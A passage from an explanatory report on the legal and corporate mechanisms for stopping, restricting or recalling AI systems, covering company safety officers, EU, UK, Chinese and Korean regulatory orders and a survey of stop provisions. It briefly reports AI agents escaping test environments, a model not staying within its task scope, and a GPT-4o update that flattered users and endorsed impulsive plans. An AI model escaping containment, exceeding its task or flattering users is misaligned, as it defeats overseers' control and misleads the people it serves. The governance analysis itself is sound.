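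The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable. A governance body inside the company must approve the case before general release. The company then continues to review the case and may strengthen the safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by dangerous capability. Its top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models at that level need safeguards during development as well as before release. For the released version of Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, but for software connected directly to the model, the task ends. OpenAI warns that the classifiers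 will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

In ChatGPT, then, the last check can be a user with no particular training who wants the task finished. (The question of which officers inside these companies hold the authority to halt a model is a separate one.)

### Withdrawing a live model and holding one back

Companies have withdrawn models without any regulator's order. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Microsoft had built the bot and ran it, so it could do this without anyone else's help. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing and had to remove it again.

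OpenAI took longer to reverse an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The update made the model so eager to please that it would endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

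The delay came more from judgement than from engineering. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its measurements and a user trial looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. The dispatcher and the engineer with the healthy dashboard had the same dispute, and there too the measurements were given more weight at first.

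OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 were a different kind of decision, because the public did not yet have the model. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

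OpenAI also paused other work at the same time. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks to secure its research systems. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

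Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), the problem was that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

Holding back a release is easier than withdrawing a live model. The company loses expected revenue, but no customer's service breaks, and there are no copies or half-finished tasks to track down. So the Astra decisions are decent evidence that OpenAI will delay a product even when it loses revenue by doing so, but weaker evidence about what it would do with a model people already depend on.

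An unreleased model can also be harmful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August announcement. Changing the release date would not stop an escape like that, so the company has to stop the agents directly.

Public accounts of company decisions also need to be read with care. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used media articles to classify responses to AI incidents, including restrictions on a system. They warn that a report of a restriction doesn't establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked.

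The companies clearly acted in the Tay and GPT-4o cases, but both were fairly easy. Nobody relied on Tay, and OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o. A harder case would be a fault in a model that runs emergency dispatch in several countries, where the previous version has the same fault and switching the model off would also put patients at risk.

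## Named officers: whom the law and companies make responsible

If a model that runs emergency dispatch in several countries developed a fault, someone at the developer would have to decide whether to switch it off. Several laws require companies to name a responsible person to regulators, and some AI companies have created their own safety officers and committees. Regulators can contact most of these people and seek penalties against some of them, but few of the roles include the power to shut down a system.

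### Contacts, representatives and compliance heads under EU platform law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is relevant when a company builds an AI system into a platform. Suppose the AI assistant on a very large social network starts recommending dangerous doses of a common painkiller, and the network's American owner has no establishment in the EU.

Articles 11 and 12 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, require the owner to provide one electronic contact point for authorities and another for users. The users' contact point cannot be fully automated, so a worried parent should be able to reach a person. Neither article sets a deadline for replying or gives the person who replies any authority over the assistant.

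Article 13 requires the owner to appoint a legal representative in the EU, whom authorities can address in addition to or instead of the owner. The representative may be a person or another company, according to *Designation of legal representatives* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The owner must give the representative "necessary powers and sufficient resources" to comply with the authorities' decisions, and the representative can be liable if the obligations are not met.

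Once an authority has ordered the assistant switched off, the representative should be able to get that done. But this power comes from the owner, who only has to grant it for decisions that authorities have already made. A representative who notices the bad advice before any regulator does has no right under Article 13 to stop it.

The most senior of these roles is the head of compliance, which only very large platforms and search engines must have. Under Article 41, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body. The company must give this person's name to the Commission and to its national regulator. The head of compliance may warn the management body about risks, and the compliance team's tasks include "ensuring" that the company takes effective measures against them.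 But the article does not give the head or the team the power to order such measures or to suspend a feature.

The company cannot remove the head of compliance without the management body's approval. This helps protect the officer from a product manager who resents a warning, but it is less useful when the management body itself objects to the warning.

### Managers whom Ofcom can ask a company to name

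The UK's approach is harsher on individuals but narrower than people often suppose. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, formally demands information from a company, section 103 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets it require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure that the company complies.

Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the named manager commits a crime if the company fails to comply and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this. The same applies if the company gives false information, destroys information, or supplies information in encrypted form to keep Ofcom from understanding it. Managers have a defence if they didn't know that the company had named them, or if they had held the post too briefly to prevent a failure to comply.

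All these offences concern information. If the painkiller advice injured a British user, the named manager would not be liable under section 110 for leaving the assistant running, as long as the company answered Ofcom's questions fully and honestly.

Another offence relates more directly to the harm. If Ofcom finds that a company has broken its duties, it can issue a "confirmation decision" setting out what the company must do. Under section 138, *Confirmation decisions* (2024), a recipient who fails to meet certain requirements without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. The requirements must concern specified duties to protect children, or child sexual abuse material. The recipient will usually be the company, but *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm RPC, explains that officers can also be liable for a company's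 offence if they consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. RPC adds that the Act does not create wholesale criminal liability for directors.

Ofcom issues a confirmation decision after it has investigated, so section 138 gives a manager a strong reason to obey the decision but little reason to act during an incident. Blocking a service is also slow, because Ofcom must apply to a court.

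Ofcom does use its information powers. In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not responding to an information request, in addition to £700,000 for having no age checks (Ofcom, 2026). Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on their content moderation and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Both fines were against a company, though, and a manager abroad may be harder to reach. Ofcom's online safety director wrote to a parliamentary committee that it can be particularly challenging to recover money from overseas sites with no UK assets (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

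Ofcom's codes of practice on illegal content recommend, separately from any information request, that every service name a person who answers to its most senior governing body for compliance with the relevant safety duties. The role is not strictly compulsory, because a service may meet its duties in another way. The recommendation leaves the company to decide what that person may switch off.

### Representatives and risk owners under the AI Act

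Article 22 of the AI Act will require companies based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU for high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules. Article 54 has required a similar representative for general-purpose models since August 2025, except for some open-source models.

These representatives mainly check and keep documents, answer requests and cooperate when authorities act to reduce a risk. They cannot halt a system. If they have reason to think the company is breaking the Act, they must end their mandate and immediately explain why to the market surveillance authority (for a high-risk system) or the AI Office (for a general-purpose model).

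Such a resignation could be a valuable warning, since the representative has seen the company's documents and gives up a paying client by leaving. But it doesn't affect the running system, and it leaves the company without its designated contact in the EU just when the authorities are most likely to need one.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models focuses more on roles inside the company. Under Measure 8.1, signatories should define responsibility for systemic risk at four levels: oversight by the board or an independent body, ownership by the executives whose work creates the risk, support and monitoring by a separate executive, and internal assurance. The executive in charge of monitoring, such as a chief risk officer, should not also run research or product development. Under Measure 8.2, signatories should provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these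 jobs.

This is better designed than the DSA's compliance role in one respect, because it makes the people who build the model, and can change it, responsible for its risks. But the measure doesn't settle whether the monitoring executive can overrule the head of product, so a company could comply and still have the two arguing while the model runs.

### Officers and committees that companies create themselves

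Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has had more authority than any of the officers these laws require. Under version 2.2 of the company's scaling policy, from 2025, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate for training or release to proceed. If they decided to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The officer also received staff reports of breaches of the policy and had to tell the board promptly about serious ones.

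A joint decision gives the officer something close to a veto, although the officer works for the other decision-maker. The policy also promised emergency procedures, including restricting access to a released model if nothing else would contain the danger, but it did not give the officer sole authority to order this.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

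The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general, who could have challenged the change, published the conditions for not objecting. One was that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This is unusual among company safety roles because OpenAI made the promise to a public official and cannot remove it by changing a policy without notice.

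Still, a board committee is poorly suited to handling a live incident, because its members have other jobs and have to be briefed. At OpenAI, the staff whom the monitoring system pages are best placed to stop a runaway agent quickly, although no statute discussed here requires OpenAI to name them.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these bodies made a particular decision. For example, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported only that Sam Altman's company had halted the rollout.

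### The White House accord

The day after that decision, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on managing such risks. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

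1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

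The second layer comes closest to having the power to stop a model, because fixing a problem might mean switching the model off. But the accord, as quoted, does not specify whether the internal team may do that over the chief executive's objections. The external auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, which takes longer than responding to an alarm.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised to. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing".

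The accord's best feature may be its suggestion that lawmakers could later turn the steps into law. If they do, they should add rules on who can order a stop and what happens if an executive refuses.

### Staff who raise a danger

Employees often notice problems before any officer does. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

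California's SB 53 protects some employees in this position. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

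The protection has two limits. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product who discovers a problem may fall outside it. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", for which SB 53 sets a high threshold, and a weakness in a test environment might not look that serious until an agent has exploited it. The second ground helps somewhat, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and an employee can report a departure from one without claiming that it poses a catastrophic risk.

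SB 53 gives no employee the right to stop a model. California's refinery rules go further by letting any employee at least recommend a shutdown. An AI developer could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

| Role | Source | Duty | Power to halt | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points | DSA, Articles 11 and 12 | Receive messages from authorities and users | None | None |
| Legal representative | DSA, Article 13 | Receive and comply with authorities' decisions | Whatever the company grants in order to carry out those decisions | Yes, for breaches of the DSA |
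| Head of compliance | DSA, Article 41 | Monitor compliance and report to the management body | None | None in the article |
| Named senior manager | Online Safety Act, sections 103 and 110 | Take all reasonable steps to get an information notice answered properly | None | Criminal |
| Accountable individual | Ofcom's codes | Answer to the governing body for compliance | None specified | None from the role alone |
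| Authorised representative | AI Act, Articles 22 and 54 | Keep documents, cooperate, resign if the company breaks the Act | None | Fines for breaching Article 22 duties, once they apply |
| Risk owners and monitors | Code of Practice, Measure 8.1 | Manage and check systemic risk | None specified | None from the Code |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Carry out the policy and report serious breaches to the board | Joint decision with the chief executive on training and release | None from the policy |
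| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's framework | Recommend | None; the chief executive decides | None from the framework |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board; Delaware's conditions | Oversee safety decisions | May halt a release | None specific to the role |
| Internal team and board committee | White House accord | Check controls and see that the company fixes problems | None specified | None |
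| Risk staff | SB 53 | None; may report a danger | None | None; protected from retaliation |

### Does naming a person make timely action likelier?

Nobody at Davis station had the job of pressing the stop button. Naming someone ought to help, because that person knows the decision is theirs and that others will ask about it afterwards.

The idea has been tested longest in British finance. After the 2008 crisis, few senior bankers faced penalties, partly because responsibility was so spread out that regulators could not hold any one person responsible for a failure. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires each firm to set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

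In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and a general improvement in behaviour doesn't show that anyone stops a failing system sooner.

The TSB case is closer to an AI incident. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without properly checking that assurance. An ambulance service could make the same mistake by accepting an AI firm's word about a new agent.

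The fine came in April 2023, five years after the failure. That was too late to help TSB's customers, but it gives other technology chiefs a reason to ask harder questions before they switch a system on. Personal liability probably improves this kind of preparation more than it improves decisions during an incident, when people have little time to consider how a regulator might judge them years later.

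In 2018 the regulators also used the regime to fine a chief executive, Jes Staley of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior hire. A reporting channel at an AI company would likewise be of little use if the chief executive could try to identify the people who use it.

One objection is that companies will appoint scapegoats. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone and could have braked, so she was not simply a "liability sponge" in Elish and Hwang's sense. But Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and Vasquez had no part in that decision.

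Named officers may also act defensively. Someone who is liable for harm but not for needless interruptions will tend to stop a system too readily, while someone whose bonus depends on keeping it running will wait too long. Either mistake could kill patients in the ambulance example. A liability rule would have to protect a reasonable decision to stop the system or keep it running, even if the decision turned out badly.

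The objection about control seems the most serious for the roles in the table. A British bank's senior managers usually run the part of the business they answer for, so the threat of a penalty falls on someone who can change how it operates. The same could be true of an AI company's chief executive or head of research. It is much less true of a DSA legal representative in Dublin, who can be liable for a platform whose engineers are in California and may never have met the representative.

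Section 110 of the Online Safety Act limits managers' liability fairly well. Managers are liable only for answering information requests, and only if they failed to take reasonable steps. The company must also consider them able to ensure that the requests are answered. Defensive behaviour does little harm here, since the worst result is probably an over-thorough reply to Ofcom. Extending the same liability to live incidents would be fair only if the manager also had the power to have the system switched off.

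For that purpose, the most useful person to name is whoever is on duty at the time. That person needs access to the controls, written permission to use them without calling an executive first, and a deputy for when they are unavailable. The employer should also promise not to punish them for a stop they make in good faith that proves unnecessary. In the ambulance service this would be the night supervisor, who is far too junior for most of the roles in the table.

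## Regulators' orders to correct or withdraw an AI system

The night supervisor can disconnect the agent only in her own control room. A regulator can make the agent firm switch it off for other ambulance services too, by issuing a corrective order. This is an order to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a system after the regulator has found a breach of the rules or a risk.

In the EU, much of the legal basis for these orders comes from product law. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) governs how national authorities deal with unsafe or non-compliant products, from toys to pressure equipment. The AI Act extends it to AI systems and to every party the Act covers, including deployers. An authority can therefore issue orders to the ambulance service as well as the agent firm.

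### The EU procedure, step by step

The main procedure is in the EU AI Act's *Article 79*:

1. An authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The reason could be an incident report, a news story or a complaint from a dispatcher.
2. The authority evaluates whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The operator must cooperate, but the article sets no time limit for the evaluation.
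3. If the authority finds a breach, it must normally give the operator at least 10 working days to respond before it issues an order. In urgent cases it may issue the order first, but must then hear the operator as soon as possible and promptly review the order.
4. The authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days, or less if the law for that type of product sets a shorter limit. The operator must do this for every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
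5. If the operator does not comply, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system on its national market. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states.
6. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

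The EU-level review comes last and need not delay stopping the system, because the national measure stays in place unless the Commission finds it unjustified. The earlier hearing and operator's deadline can take 25 working days (five weeks), on top of the time the evaluation takes. The process may take longer in some countries, because the 2019 regulation allows member states to require authorities to get court approval before using a power.

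The review is faster for practices that the Act bans, with 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision. An authority could already use Article 79 against an app that makes nude images of identifiable people without their consent.

Two related procedures cover narrower problems. Under Article 80, an authority can re-examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, and can order the provider to comply if the classification was wrong. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as a missing CE marking or missing technical documentation. If the provider does not correct them, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled. Perez notes that the documentation has to assess the system's human-oversight measures, including the stop button. A provider that never wrote that assessment could therefore face a recall.

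### Systems that comply but are still dangerous

An order under Article 79 depends on a breach. Under Article 82, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people or another public interest, it must require the operator to remove the risk. This would apply if the ambulance agent had passed every required test and its paperwork was complete, but it consistently ranked callers with one regional accent too low.

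This largely fills the gap that Article 20 leaves for dangerous systems that meet every requirement. But it applies only after an evaluation, and the authority sets the deadline, with no 15-day maximum.

Article 82 is also weaker across borders, although the operator must fix every affected system in the EU. Perez points out that when the Commission upholds a measure against a non-compliant system, every member state must restrict that system, but under Article 82 the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified and may propose others. If the agent firm fixed the accent problem in Ireland but not in France, Article 82 would not oblige the French authority to act.

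Perez also groups Article 82 with powers that depend on a detected breach. That seems to be a mistake, since the article applies only to systems that comply.

### Can a regulator stop a system that is already running?

In ordinary product law, a recall means getting a product back from the people who have it, which doesn't work for software on a customer's server. The AI Act's broader definition, in Article 3(16), also covers "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system, so a recall order could require switching off the ambulance agent in the middle of a shift.

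This is hard to reconcile with one of Perez's main claims about the EU. He argues that the Act entrusts the "operational stop" to private parties, namely the overseer, who has the stop button, and the deployer, which has a duty to suspend use. He writes that "no public authority is empowered to invoke it", and in his survey he describes the EU's public powers as covering only a system's availability on the market.

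The claim is correct that an authority can't press the stop button, and Article 14 gives it no right to tell the overseer to do so. But an authority can get the same result by ordering a recall. The corrective actions listed in the 2019 regulation also include destroying a product "or otherwise rendering it inoperable". Perez acknowledges in a footnote that the definition of recall extends the authorities' powers to a system in operation, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

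Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority normally has to find a breach, order the operator to act, and wait for the operator to fail before imposing its own measure. Article 73(8) provides a faster route for serious incidents. It requires an authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving an incident report, and refers to Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 for what those measures are.

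Article 19 concerns products that present a serious risk, meaning that the likelihood and severity of harm together call for rapid intervention. Authorities must ensure that such a product is withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk, or that its supply is prohibited. They must base the decision on a risk assessment, but they don't need to find a breach or first give the operator a chance to correct the problem. Article 19 itself doesn't require an incident report, and the seven days are a maximum, so an authority with enough evidence can act on the first day.

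These provisions show that a public power exists, which answers part of Perez's concern, but they give less assurance that it will work in time. Reports tend to come late, and the word "appropriate" lets an authority conclude that the company's own fix is enough. The authority also depends on the operator to carry out the order, and neither provision explains how to bring a system to a safe state.

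Perez also objects that the Act does not require companies or authorities to confirm that a system has stopped running. The European Union's 2019 regulation helps here, because it requires authorities to have procedures for checking that operators have taken the required corrective action. A check weeks later would be of little use to the ambulance service, but an authority could ask for proof the same day.

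### An order against the ambulance agent

In the 2028 version of the ambulance example, a patient died early on Saturday, and the agent firm found similar rankings at two other customers by 05:30. Suppose the firm reported this at once and the authority opened the report on Monday at 09:00.

The ordinary procedure would take about six weeks if the authority spent one week on its evaluation and allowed the full time for the hearing and the correction. In that time, an agent that was still connected would rank roughly 17,000 more calls at this one service. But the authority already knows of a death, has a call log and has seen the same pattern at two other customers. That is probably enough for it to find a serious risk, skip the prior hearing and issue an order on Monday morning.

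The order would change little at the ambulance service, which should already have suspended the agent. It would matter more for the other two customers, who may not have noticed anything, and for the agent firm, which can disable the agent everywhere. If the firm is in another EU country, the authority can ask its counterpart there to enforce the order. The counterpart must act without delay but may refuse if the request would substantially impair its own work.

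The order should also cover what happens after the agent stops. It could require staff to re-sort the downgraded calls by hand, and give a service without enough staff on shift a short time to bring in more.

The company that hosts the agent is harder to regulate, because the AI Act has no category for it. The 2019 regulation might help. It lets an authority require internet services to restrict access to an "online interface" if nothing else will eliminate a serious risk and the operator has ignored an order to remove content or display a warning. The definition covers any software through which an operator gives customers access to its products, although the provision seems aimed at web shops. If dispatchers use the agent through a web application, an authority could argue that the provision covers the host. This would partly fill a gap identified by Perez, who finds that no AI instrument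 in force is addressed to the infrastructure beneath AI systems.

In December 2026, the authority would have a much weaker case. The high-risk requirements would not yet apply, so the agent could not breach them, and Article 82 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. The best remaining basis would be Article 19 of the 2019 regulation, which does not require a breach. The agent firm's lawyers could respond that the exemption for older systems protects the agent and that the 2019 regulation gives way where the AI Act has more specific rules, and they might succeed.

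### The AI Office's powers over systems

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office strong powers over the systems it alone supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 75a gives the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority. These expressly include the listed corrective actions, one of which is "rendering it inoperable". The Office may use its powers before it opens a formal investigation. This is probably the clearest public power in the Act to have a running system disabled.

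According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office must notify the national authority for each affected market before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system.

A formal finding of non-compliance takes longer because the Office must first send the company its preliminary findings. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company offers commitments, and it can make those commitments binding and close the case. If it orders the company to comply, it sets a "reasonable period" for compliance. This process is sensible for a dispute about documentation but would be too slow for an agent that is misranking emergency calls.

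If the model firm had bought the agent firm on the Friday, the national authority could no longer order the agent firm to stop. It would have to ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it intends to act. There are two faster options. The agent firm's incident report would go to the Office, so the seven-day limit for taking measures would apply there too. The national authority could also still order the ambulance service to disconnect the agent.

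### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. It has three main powers it can use before imposing a fine.

The European Commission can request documents and information from the model's provider under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests in October 2026.

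Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. The Act's scientific panel of outside experts can prompt an evaluation by alerting the Office to a concrete risk.

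Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, a provider that refuses such a request can face a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 seems to let the Commission act quickly. It requires an evaluation before the Commission requests that a provider reduce a systemic risk, but not before it requests that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. Those measures only have to be "necessary and appropriate". A court might expect an evaluation anyway, particularly for a model that thousands of businesses use. Providers have the same right to a hearing as other operators, with the same exception for urgent cases.

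The power has a significant gap, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's supply to others. The models in the summer's break-ins were being tested inside the companies that made them, so taking them off the market would not have stopped the agents. A request to reduce the risk might have covered the testing, but it requires an evaluation first. Recall also does little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot disable copies on other people's computers.

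If the fault in the ambulance agent lay in the underlying model, the national authority could ask the Commission to use these powers. It could also ask the AI Office to obtain information that the model firm had withheld, which the Office must supply within 30 days. In the meantime, it would be quicker to have each agent built on that model disconnected.

### Orders in China and South Korea

China's regulators can order a company to suspend an AI service. Under Article 21 of the country's 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty for a violation, regulators may issue warnings, publicise their criticism or order corrections within a set period. If the company refuses to make the corrections, or "the circumstances are serious", they are to order it to suspend the service.

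Perez describes suspension as the last step in this escalation. In the unofficial translation he reproduces, however, refusal and serious circumstances are alternative grounds for suspension, which suggests that a regulator could order one in a serious incident without waiting for a company to ignore a warning.

Under Article 24 of China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July, a provider that discovers a major security threat in its service must respond with steps such as limiting functions or stopping the service, and must store the relevant records. Perez notes that few other laws specify what a company must preserve when it stops a system. Under Article 30, regulators may require a provider to suspend new registrations or related services. If the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious, they are to order it to stop providing the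 service. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan even where the service has harmed people's lives or health, so an order to stop is the more serious threat to a large company.

South Korea's AI Framework Act is closer to the ordinary EU procedure. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT can investigate a suspected violation and then order the company to "cease or correct" it. Perez emphasises that this is an order to end a violation rather than to halt a running system. The two can coincide. If a company provided a high-impact system without assigning anyone to oversee it, the minister could order it to stop providing the system until someone was in place. But Article 40 would not help with an agent that meets all its legal duties and still endangers patients. (An older Korean law has a separate emergency shutdown clause.)

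| Provision | Who decides | What they must establish | Time limit | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | A risky system breaches the Act | 15 working days at most for the operator | Recall, including disabling |
| EU AI Act, Article 82 | National authority | A high-risk system complies but is still dangerous | Set by the authority | All appropriate measures to remove the risk |
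| EU AI Act, Article 73(8), with Article 19 of the 2019 regulation | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it alone supervises | A serious risk, after an incident report | 7 days for the authority | Recall or a ban on supply |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Commission | Restriction or withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | None | Recall of the model |
| China, 2023 measures, Article 21 | Relevant regulators | A violation, with a refusal to correct it or serious circumstances | None for the suspension | Suspension of the service |
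| China, 2026 measures, Article 30 | Relevant regulators | A violation, with a refusal to correct it or serious circumstances | None for the order to stop | End of the service |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | A violation, after an investigation | None | Order to cease the violation |

The Chinese and Korean orders target a company's service or its violation of the rules. Only the EU's definition of the measure expressly includes disabling a system that a customer already has. The EU is also the only one of the three to set a deadline for the regulator itself.

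### How rare are binding stop provisions?

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, the two sets of Chinese measures, South Korea's AI Framework Act and its older Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, and Vietnam's AI law.

He counted a provision if it gives someone the power to order an interruption, or requires someone to carry one out or make one possible. The interruption may be to a system's operation or to a service. An order to end a violation counts if obeying it might mean withdrawing the system, so Korea's Article 40 is included. He did not count measures against a single user or the removal of an app from an app store.

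This test is fairly generous. California's law passes because it requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. This requirement has little to do with stopping a dangerous system. By Perez's count, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop an AI system in operation.

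However, the total of forty makes the result look starker than it is. Thirteen of the instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, which are similar enough that Perez puts them in a single row of his table. Others are technical standards or company policies, which do not normally bind anyone. If the chatbot laws count as one, the table has sixteen national and regional entries, and seven of them contain a binding provision. Two of the other nine are a voluntary White House accord and an executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement.

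Perez's selection also leaves out laws that govern older activities in which AI is now used. He gives the example of a Texas vehicle law that requires officials to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation if it is not in a safe condition to operate. The survey is therefore good evidence that laws written for AI seldom provide for stopping a system, but it does not measure how often a regulator could order a stop under other laws.

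## Interim and crisis orders against online platforms and chatbots

Laws on online platforms and personal data can also apply to AI systems, and some let a regulator act before it has finished investigating. An interim measure is a temporary order based on a suspected breach and an urgent risk. A crisis mechanism responds to an outside threat, such as a war or an epidemic, so it does not require a breach.

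The owner of the social network whose AI assistant recommends dangerous doses of a painkiller has probably broken the DSA if it launched the assistant without assessing its risks. The Commission could then consider an interim measure. If the assistant works properly but false cures are spreading on every large network during an epidemic, the owners may not have broken any rule, so only a crisis mechanism would fit.

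### Who can order an interim measure, and on what evidence

| Power | Who decides | What they need | Time limits | Court needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 70 | Commission | A likely breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users | No deadline to act; the order runs for a set period and is renewable | No |
| DSA, Article 51(2) | Regulator in the platform's home country, or a court there | A risk of serious harm | Set by national law | Depends on the country |
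| DSA, Article 51(3) | Court, at that regulator's request | A continuing breach that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening life or safety, after other powers have failed | At least two weeks for comments; access restricted for four weeks, renewable | Yes |
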